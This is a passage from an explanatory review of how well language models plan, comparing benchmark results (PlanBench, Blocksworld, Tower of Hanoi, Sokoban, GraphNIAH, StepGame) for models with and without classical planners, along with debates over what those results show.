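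On PlanBench, a set of planning tasks for language models, the system made an enormous difference to one model and none to another. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocks, with disguised names | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
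| Logistics, with disguised names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

Another language model judged the plans, and its scores for the same answers varied by up to 12 percentage points between runs. Differences of a point or two could come from this variation alone, but a gain of 40 points or more could not. Built-in search raised GPT-5.4's score to almost perfect. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well without it, so these tasks do not require built-in search.

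The planner did not always help. On scheduling and trip-planning questions, which are hard because many conditions must be satisfied at once, the results for both models hardly changed. On Sokoban puzzles with corridors 90 to 100 squares long, GPT-5 improved from 34 to 40 per cent, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76 to 68 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78 to 20. The planner's search is reliable, so these losses most likely come from the translation. A model that can solve a puzzle directly may still describe it incorrectly in PDDL.

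### Costs and guarantees

| Method | What people supply | Main cost | What a failure to find a solution shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped network | Puzzles with answers | New training for each kind of puzzle | Nothing certain |
| Continuous thoughts | Worked solutions | Slow training, steps nobody can read | Nothing certain |
| Network with Monte Carlo tree search | Exact rules and a search program | Many runs of the network per move | Nothing certain, unless the search covers every line |
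| Language model with a complete planner | A formal language and a planner | Several model calls, possibly a very long search | No plan exists for the problem as translated |

A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. When the number of possible situations is finite, it can also establish that there is no plan. Asked for a route from the office to the attic, breadth-first search lists the six rooms it can reach and stops when it has none left to examine. Since the attic is not on the list, this proves that there is no route, and anyone can check the proof. A trained network may also answer that there is no route, and may nearly always be right, but its answer is a prediction. The Tiny Recursive Model's halting output is also a prediction, since it only estimates the probability that an answer is correct.

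A complete planner may run out of time or memory before it finishes, because the number of situations can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The planner's guarantee also applies only to the formal description it is given. If the language model leaves out the link from the garden to the bathroom, the map will be wrong, and the planner will correctly prove that the bathroom can't be reached on that map.

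Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A short program can follow a proposed route and confirm that every link exists, whether the route came from a planner, a looped network or a language model. If a learned model's plans must pass such a checker, every accepted plan is valid for the formal problem. But even a hundred rejected proposals don't prove that no valid plan exists. Only an exhaustive search or a separate proof could show that.

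## Tests of deployed language models on planning problems

For years, language models were bad at planning without an external planner. *PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of planning tests and found GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change". Much of the early evidence came from Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time.

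Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave ten language models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best of them, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent. They also tested the same problems in disguise, with different names for everything. The question about rooms might look like this:

```
          plain                     disguised
action    go from A to B            zorp A B
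needs     at A, link from A to B    fep A, quil A B
result    at B, no longer at A      fep B, no longer fep A
```

A conventional planner does the same work on the original and disguised versions of a problem because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. Every language model solved less than 5 per cent of the disguised problems. When the prompt explained how to translate the names back, GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent. Valmeekam and colleagues took these results as evidence that the models were retrieving something close to a remembered plan.

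OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, did much better in September 2024:

| Problems | Best earlier model (%) | o1-preview (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| The same, disguised | 4.3 | 52.8 |
| The same, with random strings for names | 0 | 37.3 |
| 6 to 20 blocks, plans of 20 to 40 steps | – | 23.6 |

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognized 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. When random strings replaced the names, it called 11.5 per cent of the solvable problems impossible. An exhaustive search would have avoided both mistakes and been easy to run, since five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways. The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost, while o1-preview cost about $42 per 100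 problems.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, argued that models of this new kind also break down once problems become large enough. They used four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
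| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one free space, never moving backwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 trips for 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks | depends on the stacks |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Their accuracy eventually fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write less, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Versions of Claude and DeepSeek without long written reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles but failed sooner as the size increased. Putting the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt made little difference.

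Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The most damaging objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had counted as failures River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Lawsen also argued that long Hanoi solutions exceed the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens, but a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which is over the limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

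The objection about output length explains little of the collapse, because most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen concedes this, and also concedes that the test with programs had too few trials. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the impossible river-crossing puzzles and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and pointed out that the errors come early. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically comes around move 40 of the 255 needed.

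A constant error rate per move cannot explain the collapse either. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If that means 95 per cent, it made about one mistake in 600 moves, and at that rate it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about two thirds of the time. Its actual accuracy was close to zero, so something about the larger puzzle made each move harder.

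In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which is further evidence that answer length was not the main problem.

Tower of Hanoi hardly tests search, because someone who knows the rule for solving it never has to compare alternatives. To move eight disks, one moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the seven on top of it. The same rule applies to the seven, and so on down to a single disk. A model that can write a program that solves the puzzle but can't list the moves has trouble carrying out a long procedure in text. That is a serious weakness, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can search.

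River Crossing is more informative. With three pairs, the puzzle has at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, so the search is tiny, but the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested mostly failed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but this requires no search, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, in 197 trips. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. These puzzles are much smaller, but they require the model to search for a solution because two pairs do not fit in the boat.

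### Language models against the best planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test, which they updated in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. Each model received the formal description of the task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The planners the models were compared with had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

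Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, was the best of the three planners. The table compares it with two of the language models, first with ordinary names and then with all names replaced by random strings.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
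| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the planning tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the original tasks but none of the disguised versions, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 of the original tasks and 93 of the disguised versions. The earlier conclusion that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date.

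Gemini leads the planners by only 11 tasks, though, and it had one attempt at each task. The three planners also have different strengths. Taking the best planner for each domain would give 253 solved tasks, slightly more than Gemini solved.

Disguising the names in a planning problem does not change the search problem, so any loss in performance must come from how the model handles the description. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed Blocksworld's vocabulary, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5 to 40.0 per cent. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks out of 245 is very small by comparison.

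One possible reason is that Gemini recognized some of the domains despite the disguise. Its written reasoning often identified Sokoban, for example, from the structure of the rules. Corrêa and colleagues found that it consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never recognized the other four domains. But recognition does not seem to have affected the score much. Gemini went from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the four domains it recognized, and from 141 to 134 in the other four.

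### Long plans and hard choices

Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's plans for the lift had 1,729. Models in the Hanoi experiments had gone wrong after about 40 moves, so this is a big improvement in accuracy over long outputs, but it is weaker evidence of search. A lift can collect and deliver its passengers one after another, and no choice along the way can make the plan fail. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table first and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, which always works if any valid plan will do. In Spanner, it is enough to pick up every tool on the way to the gate.

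Sokoban, where boxes can get stuck, has no such recipe. The three planners solved 22, 21 and 17 of the 45 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 solved 15 each and DeepSeek-R1 solved 10. When the tasks were disguised, GPT-5 solved only 7 and DeepSeek-R1 solved none.

Whether a task needs search does not reliably predict whether planners or language models do better. Gemini beat every planner in Floortile, where robots can block their own way with wet paint. It fell far behind in Rovers, although the difficulty there seems to lie more in coordinating many tasks than in avoiding dead ends. Gemini also solved 14 disguised Sokoban puzzles. It recognized the game, but knowing the rules is not enough to solve a new puzzle, so this result is hard to explain without some examination of alternatives.

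Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. They note that planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plans, so requiring those would change the comparison considerably. Unstacking every block, for example, is valid but often takes more moves than necessary. Confirming that a plan is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and a language model's answer doesn't show that this has been done.

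The planners also need far fewer computing resources than the language models. They run on one processor core and typically solve a task in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Gemini sometimes used its full limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a disguised task.

### Tests closer to path finding and positional reasoning

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) contains the modern test most similar to bAbI's path-finding task. The prompt is about 200,000 tokens long and includes the reference lists of several hundred recent scientific papers among unrelated text. The model has to determine whether a series of citations connects one paper to another. It may follow citations in either direction, like the corridors in bAbI. The graph always contains a wrong branch at least as long as the route, so the look-ahead equals the number of citations in the route, which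 is 15 for a route through 16 papers.

Two GPT-5.6 models and three Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to nearly every yes-or-no question when routes had 16 or 32 papers, so their accuracy was no better than guessing. The strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did much better. Its accuracy over all types of question was between 83 and 87 per cent for routes of up to 16 papers and fell to 59 per cent for routes of 32.

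A small change to the questions suggests why the weaker models failed. In the multiple-choice version, exactly one of four papers is reachable. Tran and Saparov added a fifth option, that none of them is, and left everything else the same:

| Model | Four options (% correct) | With "none" added (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 72 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 97 |

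The two weaker models chose "none" about 85 per cent of the time and wrote roughly half as much as before. They could evidently find many of these routes, but they stopped looking when they were allowed to answer "none". This resembles the falling effort in the puzzle experiments. To answer "none" correctly, a model would have to visit every paper connected to the start, and the models were bad at that too. When asked to count these papers, four of the eight models never got the number right. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 79 per cent of the time when the start belonged to a group of 100 connected papers, but 25 per cent of the time when the group had 250.

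The main experiments used a low reasoning setting, so the models might have done better with more effort. In a separate test of three models with more effort, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly improved, from 38 to 48 per cent, while writing eight times as many tokens. Each setting had at most 100 questions, too few to detect small gains. The long prompt also makes the task harder than finding a route on a short list of edges. *GTA* (2026) used much smaller graphs, with 15 to 40 vertices in most tasks, and reports average accuracies for two older models of up to 47.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 82.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

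For positional reasoning, the nearest equivalent is StepGame. Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, gave GPT-5.1 the same stories in several forms. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Links in the chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 99 | 92 | 86 | 71 | 61 | 58 |
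| List of relations extracted from the story | 100 | 93 | 72 | 55 | 49 | 39 |
| Grid drawn by a program | 92 | 92 | 85 | 88 | 85 | 84 |

The list states each relation explicitly but leaves the model to combine them, and it made long chains harder. The grid helped because a program had already combined the relations, so GPT-5.1 only had to read off two positions. Most of its errors on long chains therefore came from combining the relations, which GPT-4 had also done poorly. On two-link chains, the length used in bAbI's positional questions, GPT-5.1 made few errors in any format.

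*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tests route finding in grid puzzles that the model solves one step at a time, with the option of going back. Stronger models rarely went back, and having the option did not help them. Long written reasoning made models three to five times as accurate, but they did not write more on harder puzzles. A model that first tries out a route in its written reasoning may not need to go back on the board.

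### What a correct plan leaves open

Nearly all the strong results come from models that write at length before they answer. These results show what written reasoning can achieve, but they provide very little evidence about internal search in a single forward pass. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning is the likely cause of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1, but the two models may differ in many other ways that OpenAI has not described.

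Outsiders also do not know everything that happens between the question and the answer. Turning off tools stops a model from calling a planner, but the company could still generate several chains of thought and select one, which would be a form of built-in search. Valmeekam and colleagues speculated that o1 did this. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so Shojaee and colleagues were able to run it on their own servers, where no hidden program could have helped it. It is weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it solved 157 tasks, which is good evidence that a language model can plan without such a program.

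Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5-mini averaged 77 per cent on four PlanBench tasks without a planner, while the newer GPT-5.4 averaged 28 per cent. GPT-5.4 probably scored lower because it wrote less before answering, not because it is so much worse at planning. A low score from one such test is therefore weak evidence of what a model cannot do, especially as companies keep releasing stronger models.

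A correct answer also reveals little about how the model found it. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from recalling a memorized answer and from relying on an association learned from many similar problems. Newly generated tasks rule out memorized answers but not learned associations, since Blocksworld and Sokoban have been standard examples for decades. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) makes a similar point about spatial benchmarks, which mostly score a model's output and show little about its internal representations.

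Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate the model's written steps, or trace, for validity and faithfulness, as well as checking the answer. A trace is valid if each step is correct and the steps fit together. For Sokoban, a program could check this by replaying every push that the model considered. A trace is faithful if the model relied on it, which researchers can test by changing an important step and seeing whether the answer changes. In some experiments, models gave the same answer after researchers had cut or corrupted their reasoning, so the trace sometimes has little effect on the answer. Nwadike and colleagues accept this, but they think researchers should measure and improve faithfulness rather than ignore the traces.

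Even a valid and faithful trace need not contain a search in the sense used here. A trace in which a lift collects one passenger after another meets their formal definition of search, even if it contains no comparison of alternatives. To find out whether Gemini searched for its Sokoban solutions, one would also have to check its traces for branches that it tried and abandoned. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and describe a mix of domain-specific tricks and general problem-solving, but they did not count such branches. Outsiders could not have counted them for o1, because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning.
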